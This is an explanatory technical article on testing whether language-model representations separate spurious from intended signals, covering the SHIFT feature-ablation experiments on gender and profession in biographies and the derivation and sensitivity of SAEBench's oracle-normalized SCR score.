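# Oracle-normalized scores for testing whether a model's internal representations separate spurious from intended signals

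## What is a spurious signal, and how can one test whether a model keeps it apart from the intended one?

A spurious signal is a property that predicts the correct label in a classifier's training data but that the classifier is not supposed to use. The intended signal is the property it is supposed to use. Suppose a classifier has to sort short professional biographies into professors and nurses. If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, gender predicts the label exactly as well as profession does. The training data cannot show which of the two the classifier has learned, so one has to test it on biographies of male nurses and female professors.

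*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets up this case with real biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. This is a biased set, meaning that the spurious and intended signals always agree. The test set was balanced, with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Biography | In the biased set? | Output of a pure profession rule | Output of a pure gender rule |
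|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor |
| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Professor |
| Female professor | No | Professor | Nurse |

Neither rule makes any errors on the biased set, and collecting more male professors and female nurses would not change that. On the balanced set, the gender rule gets only half of the professions right, the same as guessing.

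### Who decides which signal is spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the field's papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person would not have used it, or because it could do harm. All four objections apply to one of Bell and Wang's examples, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to pick up a metal token technicians place on the patient. Token positions and pneumonia rates both differed between hospitals.

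Bell and Wang also point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, so the developer's intent has to determine which one counts as right. In the biased set of biographies, for example, nothing marks gender as the wrong answer. One could equally call gender the intended signal and profession the spurious one, as some experiments in this field do.

Researchers often suggest that classifiers pick up gender because spurious features tend to be simpler than intended ones, and large models tend to learn simple patterns. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove for a regression setting that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training set. An ordinary held-out test, drawn from the same source as the training data, may therefore give higher scores to models that use the spurious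 feature.

### What the balanced set reveals

Real classifiers seldom rely on only one signal. Marks and colleagues built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and trained it on the biased set. On the balanced set, its outputs matched the true profession 61.9% of the time and the true gender 87.4% of the time, so it relied heavily on gender but also used profession.

The classifier's accuracies on profession and gender constrain each other. An output that is right about profession is also right about gender for male professors and female nurses, but wrong about gender for male nurses and female professors. The average of the two accuracies therefore cannot exceed 75%. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) notes this ceiling for classifiers of this kind. The Pythia classifier averages 74.65%, so it is almost perfect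 where the signals agree and can get better at profession only by getting worse at gender.

An average over the balanced set can still hide a group that the classifier gets badly wrong. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of signals where the classifier does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) used this measure on a task where the label was blond hair and the spurious signal was gender. Standard training reached 37.8% on the worst group, while a method that directly optimizes for the worst group reached 86.7%. In the biography experiment, the Pythia classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 24.4%. A second classifier, which Marks and colleagues built on the larger open model Gemma-2-2B, did better on average (67.7% on profession) but worse on its worst group (18.2%), so someone comparing only the averages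 would prefer it.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Most work in this field uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the channel through which a model's components pass information to one another. In Gemma-2-2B, each residual stream activation has 2,304 entries.

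A biography has many tokens and a classifier needs one input, so Marks and colleagues mean-pool: they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the biography, leaving out the padding that fills short texts up to a common length. The result is a single vector $x$. On these vectors they train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. Theirs is linear. It has a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$, and it outputs "nurse" when

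$$w \cdot x + c > 0$$

and "professor" otherwise. Training adjusts only $w$ and $c$. The language model itself stays as it was, so the gender bias in this experiment sits in the probe's weights, in the choice of which directions in the activations to rely on.

How biased a probe becomes when trained on a biased set depends on the model, the layer and the training settings. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the same pair of professions and found that those on Pythia-70M predicted gender more accurately than profession (77% against 72%), while those on Gemma-2-2B predicted profession more accurately than gender (86% against 64%). With large training batches, the Gemma probes hardly picked up gender. The Gemma probe of Marks and colleagues did rely on gender, but they had deliberately picked the layer where the probe generalized worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

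### Two ways to edit a representation

Suppose one wants to take gender out of $x$ and leave profession in. The individual entries of an activation vector are a poor place to start, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore first translate the activations into different units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a feature dictionary. This is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give, an encoder computes a list of numbers $f$ from an activation $x$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

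$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,f + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the vectors $b_E$ and $b_D$ come from training, which minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large and numerous activations, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given token. Each entry $f_i$ and the matching column $v_i$ of $W_D$ form a latent, with activation $f_i$ and direction $v_i$. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 latents each, of which around 100 are active on a typical token. One latent they found in Pythia-70M activates on female-related words in biographies of women, and another on words about nursing.

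Zero-ablation means setting a latent's activation to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The reconstruction is never exact, so researchers usually add the leftover error $x - \hat{x}$ back in afterwards. What remains is then a simple subtraction:

$$x' = x - f_i\,v_i$$

If the probe and the SAE are at the same layer, the probe's score for that activation changes by $-f_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$. An ablation therefore changes the score only if the latent was active on the text and its direction has a component along the probe's weights. Marks and colleagues used such ablations in SHIFT, a method in which a person picks out the latents unrelated to the task.

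The other way to edit is linear concept erasure, which changes activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen concept from them. It needs examples labeled for the concept, but no dictionary. The best-known version is LEACE, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (*LEACE*, 2023). They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For gender, the average over men must equal the average over women. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, it removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that evens out the variance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains. LEACE applies the same formula to every activation, whether or not the text mentions anyone's gender.

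### What "separate" means

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues test for two properties. Completeness means that a small set of latents captures a whole concept, so removing the set removes the concept. Isolation means that different concepts occupy different sets of latents, so removing one concept does not affect the others. Here, a model keeps gender and profession apart if one can remove gender through a small part of the representation without harming profession.

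This requires more than being able to read both signals off the activations. A dictionary might have just four latents, one for each row of the table above, such as a male-professor latent. A linear probe on those four activations could recover both gender and profession perfectly. But ablating the two female latents to remove gender would turn female professors and female nurses alike into rows of zeros. Their professions would be lost, and their gender would still be obvious because only women have a row of zeros, so isolation and completeness would both fail. If the dictionary instead had one latent for "female" and another for "nurse", ablating the "female" latent would remove gender and keep profession. Linear erasure would work even on the four-latent dictionary, since it could remove the one direction that contrasts the two male latents with the two female ones. Whether two signals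 are separable therefore depends on the kind of edit as well as on the activations.

A problem like the four-latent one, but milder, occurs in practice. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B represented them. Simple probes could recover all four concepts almost perfectly from the latents, and most latents responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten before its accuracy levelled off. When they increased the latent that best matched a concept, other concepts often changed too. They scored this by dividing the change in the target concept by the summed changes in the others. Standard SAEs on Pythia-70M averaged only about 0.3, and the best type they tried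 on that model reached 0.84. The sentences came from an artificial grammar, so the exact figures may not carry over to biographies, but I still take the result as a serious warning against inferring separability from probe accuracy.

Turning a latent up is also an easier test to pass than zeroing it out. SAEBench points out that turning up a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more. Zero-ablation removes a concept completely only if one has found all the latents that carry it.

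Earlier probing research had already raised the concern that a probe can find properties the model does not use, such as ones its task never required. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) therefore removed a property from the representation and measured how much the model's performance fell. The biography experiments follow the same logic, except that they measure a change in the probe's behaviour rather than the language model's. A successful edit shows that editing the activations can remove the probe's reliance on gender, but it does not show how the language model uses gender when it writes text.

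Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in the biased set. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can disentangle two such concepts without further assumptions, though in principle a couple of examples where they differ would be enough. SAEs get such examples from their own training data. Marks and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs on about two billion tokens of general text, which presumably mentions many female professors.

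### Three accuracies

Researchers measure how well an edit worked by comparing three accuracies. Each is how often a probe correctly predicts the intended signal on balanced data.

- The **biased probe** learned from the biased set and receives unedited activations. For Pythia-70M in the experiment of Marks and colleagues, this is the 61.9% on profession.
- The **edited probe** is the biased probe after the edit. In the simplest version its weights stay the same, and only the activations it receives have changed. Some experiments also retrain it on the biased set, using the edited activations.
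- The **oracle probe** learned the intended signal from unbiased data, and serves as the reference for success. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on the balanced set, with the same model and layer as the biased probe. It reached 93.0% on profession, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, and its outputs matched gender 49.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

For Pythia-70M, an edit therefore has 31.1 percentage points to recover. The oracle probe is a trained classifier that misclassifies 7% of the biographies, so its accuracy is a practical target that could change with a different training set or probe.

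## How did ablating features remove gender from a profession classifier?

Marks and colleagues tried to recover those 31.1 points without using a single labeled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Most earlier remedies for spurious signals need labeled examples in which the two signals disagree. One cannot optimize for the worst group, for instance, if two of the four groups never occur in the training data. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) relies on a person's judgement instead. It works as follows:

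1. Train a probe on the biased set.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the probe's output, and select the most influential latents.
3. Have a person inspect the selected latents and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Zero-ablate the marked latents.
5. Optionally, retrain the probe on the biased set with the ablations in place.

Step 1 produces the biased probes from the previous section. The Pythia-70M probe is at layer 4, the second-to-last layer, because that layer gave the best accuracy on held-out biographies of male professors and female nurses. On Gemma-2-2B, many layers were equally accurate on such biographies, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the one that generalized worst, layer 22. They report using it for no other choice.

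### Estimating the effect of each latent

When the SAE and the probe are at the same layer, the effect of an ablation on the probe's score is a simple product. SHIFT, however, uses SAEs throughout the model. Pythia-70M has one SAE for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and three for each layer: one for the attention output (which brings in information from other tokens), one for the output of the MLP (which processes each token by itself), and one for the residual stream. Sixteen of these SAEs lie at or before the probe's layer, and each has 32,768 latents, so there are more than half a million candidates for ablation. A latent at layer 2 affects the probe only through what later layers compute from it.

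The quantity to track is the probe's loss on a biography, $m = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Take one latent with activation $a$ on some token, and write $m(t)$ for the loss when one holds that activation at $t$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The exact effect of zero-ablating the latent is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(0) - m(a)$$

A positive value means removing the latent raises the loss, so the latent was helping the probe get the label right. In the biased set, a latent for female pronouns can help as much as one for nursing.

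Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent on every biography. A cheap substitute, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of the loss at the current activation by the size of the change:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{atp}} = m'(a)\,(0 - a)$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all latents at once. But the estimate assumes the loss is linear between $a$ and zero, so it fails when the loss is flat at $a$. The loss is roughly flat for a confident probe, because it is already close to zero and small changes barely affect it.

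Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat spots. They wanted to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and they averaged the slope along the whole path from a baseline to the actual input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied the same remedy to activations inside language models, where a zero slope can likewise hide a large effect. For zero-ablation, the version that Marks and colleagues used is

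$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{N}\,a\right)(0 - a), \qquad N = 10$$

For a single latent, this approaches the exact effect as $N$ grows, because

$$m(0) - m(a) = -a\int_0^1 m'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, ablating it to 0 changes the function by −1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of zero. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes the slope at 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The slope is 1 at the first five points and 0 at the other five, counting the corner at 1 as flat. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −2, gives the correct effect of −1.

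Integrated gradients requires ten slopes per latent instead of one. It also has to go through the model stage by stage, because it cannot handle a latent and another latent downstream of it in the same pass. Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much closer. Early latents matter a good deal for the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues later reached 86% on profession by ablating latents at the embeddings alone, compared with 88% using all sixteen SAEs.

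For each latent, Marks and colleagues summed the estimated effects over all the tokens of a biography, then averaged the sums over biographies. They kept the latents whose average exceeded a threshold in absolute value, which left 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

### Deciding which latents to ablate

Marks and colleagues inspected these latents by hand on Neuronpedia, a website that shows which passages in a large text corpus most strongly activate each latent and which output tokens the latent promotes. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to profession.

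The researchers ablated the Pythia latent for female-related words, which also promotes words like "husband" and "née". This latent is in the SAE for the layer 3 attention output. Many of the other influential latents detect gendered pronouns or names. They kept the latent for nursing terms, in the layer 2 residual stream, because the task is to tell nurses from professors. Another profession-related latent activates on passages about science and academia.

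Some latents in Gemma activate mainly on the beginning-of-sequence token. These latents can have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and did not ablate them. SHIFT also leaves the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place, so any gender information that the SAEs fail to capture still reaches the later layers.

Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable Pythia latents were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential latents for the biography task averaged 81.5, and randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. The most influential neurons for the task, which are individual entries of the activation vectors, scored only 36.0. The gender latents were therefore unusually easy to interpret, and latents for another task might not be as clear. When Karvonen and colleagues had a language model,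 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge latents instead, its agreement with their own labels was moderate. It scored 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The results

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Marks and colleagues measured on the balanced set. A good profession classifier should score high on profession and on its worst group, and close to 50 on gender.

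| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (biased probe) | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
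| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle probe | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, ablation alone recovered 26.6 of the 31.1 points, and with retraining the probe did as well as the oracle probe. On Gemma, ablation made the output almost independent of gender but raised profession accuracy by only 8.3 points. Retraining raised it by another 19.0 points, so this probe also did as well as its oracle.

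### What the comparisons rule out

**Random ablation** removes the same number of latents as SHIFT, chosen at random. It changed almost nothing, so the improvement does not come from disturbing the representation in general. But this is an easy control to beat. In Pythia's SAEs, fewer than half of the latents activated even once on a test batch of 512 tokens, so a random selection consists largely of inactive ones. Ablating all 67 influential latents without inspecting them would be a harder test of the human judgement, but the table does not include it. On Gemma, the inspection kept only three of 46 latents, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed there.

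**The neuron skyline** tests whether a dictionary is necessary. Marks and colleagues first planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One influential neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, capital letters, and numbers. They therefore used the gender labels of the balanced set, which SHIFT is not allowed to use, to pick the 55 neurons (43 for Gemma) that contributed most to predicting gender, and set each to its average value. Even with these labels, this method did worse than SHIFT on both models, and on Gemma profession accuracy fell below that of the original probe. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons that matter most for gender are also useful for profession.

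However, matching the number of units may be unfair to neurons. On the grammar task, 100 nodes, mostly latents, explained the majority of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating 55 neurons left the Pythia probe still matching gender 73.2% of the time, but ablating a larger set might remove the gender signal.

**The feature skyline** gives the same unfair advantage to latents. Without human judgement, it ablates the 55 (or 43) of the selected latents that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. SHIFT matched it on Pythia and fell 4.8 points short on Gemma, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgement was optimal or nearly so. The skyline is not a true upper limit, because it ranks latents by their effect on gender prediction and ignores how much ablating them harms profession prediction. On Pythia, SHIFT had much higher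 worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%.

The two selections had to overlap heavily. Two sets of 55 latents drawn from the same 67 must share at least 43, and two sets of 43 drawn from 46 must share at least 40. Similar results are therefore only weak evidence of good judgement. Even a few latents can matter, though, since swapping at most three in Gemma changed worst-group accuracy by 6.7 points.

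**Concept bottleneck probing** (CBP) tests whether human knowledge about the task would be enough without any SAE. Marks and colleagues adapted it from work by Yan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. They wrote down 20 keywords, ten about medicine, such as "nurse", "triage" and "surgery", and ten about academia, such as "tenure", "faculty" and "sabbatical". For each keyword they took the model's activation on its last token and subtracted the average over all the keywords, which gave a concept vector $c_i$. They then replaced the activation vector $x$ of each biography with 20 similarities:

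$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

Finally, they trained a probe on these 20 numbers, using the biased set. No keyword mentions gender, so the probe can pick up only as much gender information as the concept vectors happen to carry. On Pythia, the vectors evidently carried some, since gender accuracy was still 60.1%.

CBP did surprisingly well for such a simple method. On Gemma it reached 90.2% on profession, far above the 76.0% of SHIFT without retraining. But CBP trains its probe after changing the representation, so the fairer comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which beat CBP by 9.8 points on Pythia and 4.8 on Gemma. Anyone who can list relevant words can therefore get most of the improvement on this task. Later papers, such as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), have used both methods as baselines for newer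 ones.

### Why retraining closes most of the remaining gap

After SHIFT, the Gemma probe is no longer biased towards gender, but it gets a quarter of the professions wrong. The table gives enough information to estimate where those errors are. On a balanced set, accuracy on examples where the signals agree equals profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50. On examples where they disagree, it equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50.

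| Gemma probe | Male professors and female nurses | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| SHIFT | 77.5 | 74.5 |

Ablation more than doubled accuracy on male nurses and female professors, where gender is misleading, but the probe now makes new mistakes on male professors and female nurses. The worst group, at 50.0%, must be either male nurses or female professors, because otherwise another group would need an accuracy above 100%. The other of the two must then be at about 99%. Since the probe recognizes nearly everyone in one profession but misses half the men or women in the other, it is probably predicting the first profession too often.

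A misplaced cutoff would produce this result. The probe learned its weights $w$ and constant $c$ from activations that included gender. Ablation removes the gender latents' contribution from every score, and unless $c$ changes too, many biographies' scores end up on the wrong side of zero. The weights on profession may also be too small, since the original probe could rely heavily on gender to classify biographies. And some of the ablated latents may have carried information about profession.

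Retraining fits new values of $w$ and $c$ to the ablated activations without changing the language model. It uses the same male professors and female nurses from which the first probe learned mostly gender. With the gender latents set to zero, profession is the easiest remaining way to predict the labels, so retraining now produces a profession classifier. Retraining without the ablation would only reproduce the original probe.

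Retraining could have brought the bias back if enough gender information had survived in the reconstruction errors or in latents below the threshold, but it barely changed gender accuracy, which fell from 54.0% to 52.0% on Pythia and rose from 51.5% to 52.4% on Gemma. Any gender information left in the ablated activations was therefore less useful to the new probe than profession, though a probe trained on gender labels might still find some.

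The table doesn't include retrained versions of the skylines, so they are best compared with SHIFT's results from before retraining. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered only Pythia, Marks and colleagues noted that most of the improvement came from the ablation itself.

### What SHIFT uses and what it does without

SHIFT needs the labels of the biased set, SAEs for the model, and a corpus of general text for looking up what each latent responds to. It does not need any biographies, labeled or unlabeled, in which gender and profession disagree. A person supplies the information that separates the two signals, such as knowing that the word "husband" should not count as evidence about someone's job. Marks and colleagues intend SHIFT for cases where nobody can collect labels that separate the signals, including AI systems whose training cannot distinguish good behavior from behavior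 that merely wins a human overseer's approval.

They also say that SHIFT works without knowing in advance what the spurious signal is. The experiment did not really test this, because the people who judged the latents had built the biased set themselves and knew to look for gender. Someone without that knowledge would probably have noticed the gender signal anyway, because many of the latents respond to gendered pronouns and names.

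## How is the oracle-normalized score computed, and how much does it depend on the oracle?

SHIFT needs a person to inspect dozens of latents, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), and later included SCR in SAEBench. Each SAE's oracle-normalized score is the share of the gap between the biased probe and the oracle probe that an ablation closes.

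### The procedure

For one pair of classes, such as professors and nurses, SCR works as follows:

1. Train the biased probe on male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to predict the spurious signal, here gender.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by how much each contributes to the gender probe's output.
4. Zero-ablate the $N$ highest-ranked latents. $N$ is the ablation budget.
5. Apply the biased probe, with its weights unchanged, to the edited activations of the balanced set, and record how often it gets the profession right.
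6. Compare this accuracy with those of the biased probe before the edit and of the oracle probe.

The probes and the SAE are at the same layer, so the language model doesn't need to run again once its activations are saved. According to Karvonen and colleagues, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, after 22 minutes of setup. Using one layer doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. On Pythia-70M, a single TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations, raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, slightly more than the sixteen SAEs of the SHIFT setup achieved together.

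SCR differs from SHIFT in two ways that affect how to interpret the score. First, it uses gender labels to find the latents, while SHIFT relies on a person's judgement. SCR is therefore an automated version of the feature skyline. It tests whether the dictionary contains latents that would remove the bias, not whether someone without gender labels could find them. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to SHIFT, in which they ranked latents by their contribution to the biased probe and had a language model filter out the ones related to profession. Scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the language model filter.

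Second, SCR omits the retraining step that produced most of SHIFT's improvement on Gemma. An SAE can therefore get a low SCR score even if its latents separate gender from profession well.

### Ranking latents by probe weights

Let $p$ be the weight vector of the gender probe, with positive scores meaning "woman", and let $v_i$ be the direction of latent $i$. The attribution of the latent is

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot p)\,\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{women}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{men}}\right)$$

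where $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation on biographies of women or of men. The first factor is the effect of one unit of activation on the probe's score. The second is how much more active the latent is on biographies of women. SHIFT had to estimate effects across many layers with integrated gradients, but here the product is exact. It is the latent's contribution to the difference between the probe's average score for women and its average score for men, and ablating the latent removes that contribution.

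Suppose a latent for words like "she" has $v_i \cdot p = 0.5$ and an average activation of 1.4 on women and 0.2 on men. Its attribution is $0.5 \times (1.4 - 0.2) = 0.6$. A latent for common punctuation might have $v_i \cdot p = 2$ and an average activation of 3 on both. Ablating it would lower every score by about 6, but its attribution is zero because its average activation is the same for women and men. A latent for words like "he" gets a positive attribution, since both $v_i \cdot p$ and the difference in activation are negative.

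A negative attribution means that the latent is more active on women but moves the score towards "man", or the reverse. SCR ranks latents by absolute value, so it can select these too, even though ablating them widens the gap between the gender probe's average scores for women and men. The ranking depends on the gender probe's weights, while the final accuracy depends on the biased probe's weights. A latent with a large effect on the gender probe may barely affect the biased probe, so ablating it uses up part of the budget with little change in the final accuracy.

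There is no agreed budget for how many latents to ablate. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues increased $N$ until SAEs differed significantly, which took more latents on larger models, and they reported results for Gemma at 50. SAEBench covers budgets up to 500 and uses 20 for its main results because a person could still inspect that many latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, treats 10 as the standard setting. The choice makes a large difference. For one Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,384 latents, Chanin measured an average score of 0.29 with 10 latents, 0.36 with 20, 0.41 with 50 and 0.30 with 500. The drop at 500 would be expected if ablating that many latents also removes information about profession.

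### From three accuracies to one score

Write $A_{\text{base}}$, $A_{\text{abl}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ for the accuracies of the biased, edited and oracle probes. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If the biased probe gets 63% right, the edited probe 88.5% and the oracle probe 93%, the edit has gained 25.5 of a possible 30 points:

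$$S = \frac{88.5 - 63}{93 - 63} = \frac{25.5}{30} = 0.85$$

These numbers are close to those for SHIFT on Pythia-70M, where the biased probe was at 61.9% and the score comes to 0.86.

For a fixed model, layer and pair of classes, $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ are the same for every SAE, so a more accurate oracle lowers every positive score by the same proportion and doesn't change the SAEs' ranking. The oracle matters when someone interprets a score of 0.85 as how much of the bias was removed, averages scores over several pairs of classes, or compares models.

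### Average accuracy or worst-group accuracy

The same formula works with worst-group accuracy in place of average accuracy. For SHIFT on Pythia, the three values are 24.4% for the biased probe, 76.0% for the edited probe and 91.9% for the oracle probe, so

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \frac{76.0 - 24.4}{91.9 - 24.4} = \frac{51.6}{67.5} = 0.76$$

Marks and colleagues published accuracies and not normalized scores, but their table contains everything needed to compute both versions for each method:

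| Method | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Random ablation | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

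Switching to the worst group lowers SHIFT's score on Pythia and raises it on Gemma. The difference depends on which groups gained and which lost.

On Pythia, ablation raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors from 24.5% to 84.5%, and lowered it by only 6.8 points on male professors and female nurses. Male nurses and female professors started almost equal, at 24.4% and 24.6%, but after the ablation one group was at 76.0% and the other at about 93%. The higher group's gain beyond 76.0% raises the average accuracy but not the worst-group accuracy.

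On Gemma, ablation raised accuracy by 38.7 points on male nurses and female professors but lowered it by 22.1 on male professors and female nurses. This loss counts against average accuracy but doesn't affect worst-group accuracy, because male professors and female nurses still did better than the worst group. The score is therefore higher here when computed from worst-group accuracy, even though the edited probe makes many new mistakes.

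On Pythia, SHIFT and the feature skyline tie on average accuracy but differ widely on worst-group accuracy, so whether two methods look equally good can depend on which accuracy is used. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier because it is measured on fewer texts. SAEBench tests on 1,000 texts, or 250 per group if the groups are equal. The standard error is 2.7 points for an accuracy of 76% on 250 texts and 1.0 point for an average accuracy of 88.5% on all 1,000. The worst-group score divides by a larger gap, 67.5 points, which roughly offsets the extra noise. One standard error in the edited probe's accuracy changes the worst-group score by about 0.04 and the average score by about 0.03.

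### How much the score moves when an accuracy changes

Write $G = A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}$ for the gap. Differentiating the score with respect to the oracle's accuracy, with the other two held fixed, gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{\text{oracle}}} = -\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{G^2} = -\frac{S}{G}$$

For the biased probe, both the numerator and the denominator change:

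$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{\text{base}}} = \frac{-G + (A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}})}{G^2} = \frac{S - 1}{G}$$

For the edited probe, the derivative is simply $1/G$. All three are inversely proportional to the gap. At a score of 0.85, an increase of one percentage point has the following effects:

| Accuracy that rises by one point | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle probe | −0.03 | −0.17 |
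| Biased probe before the edit | −0.005 | −0.03 |
| Edited probe | +0.03 | +0.20 |

An error in the oracle therefore affects high scores much more than an error in the baseline does. The reverse is true for low scores, and the two errors matter equally at a score of 0.5.

The derivatives are accurate only for small changes, and one point is not a small change when the gap is 5 points. With that gap, an edit with a score of 0.85 has gained 4.25 points. Its score would be 4.25/6 = 0.71 if the oracle were one point better, and 4.25/4 = 1.06 if it were one point worse. Errors of this size are common. On 1,000 test texts, the measured accuracy of an oracle probe with a true accuracy of 93% has a standard error of 0.8 points.

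The row for the biased probe assumes that the edited probe's accuracy stays the same, which holds if the only error is in measuring the baseline. But training the biased probe differently also changes the edited probe, because the two have the same weights. If both become one point more accurate, the gain stays the same while the gap shrinks, so the score rises by about 0.03 at a gap of 30.

The settings for training the biased probe therefore matter. With large batches, the Gemma probes of Karvonen and colleagues predicted gender correctly less than 55% of the time. Such a probe can be 95% accurate on profession, which leaves almost no gap between its accuracy and the oracle's. Smaller batches gave a more even mix of the gender and profession signals. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary.

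Karvonen and colleagues also restricted the test to pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both signals. Because of the 75% ceiling, its accuracy on each signal is therefore between 60% and 90%. This rules out the most extreme cases, but an oracle with 95% accuracy could still be only 5 points above the biased probe.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

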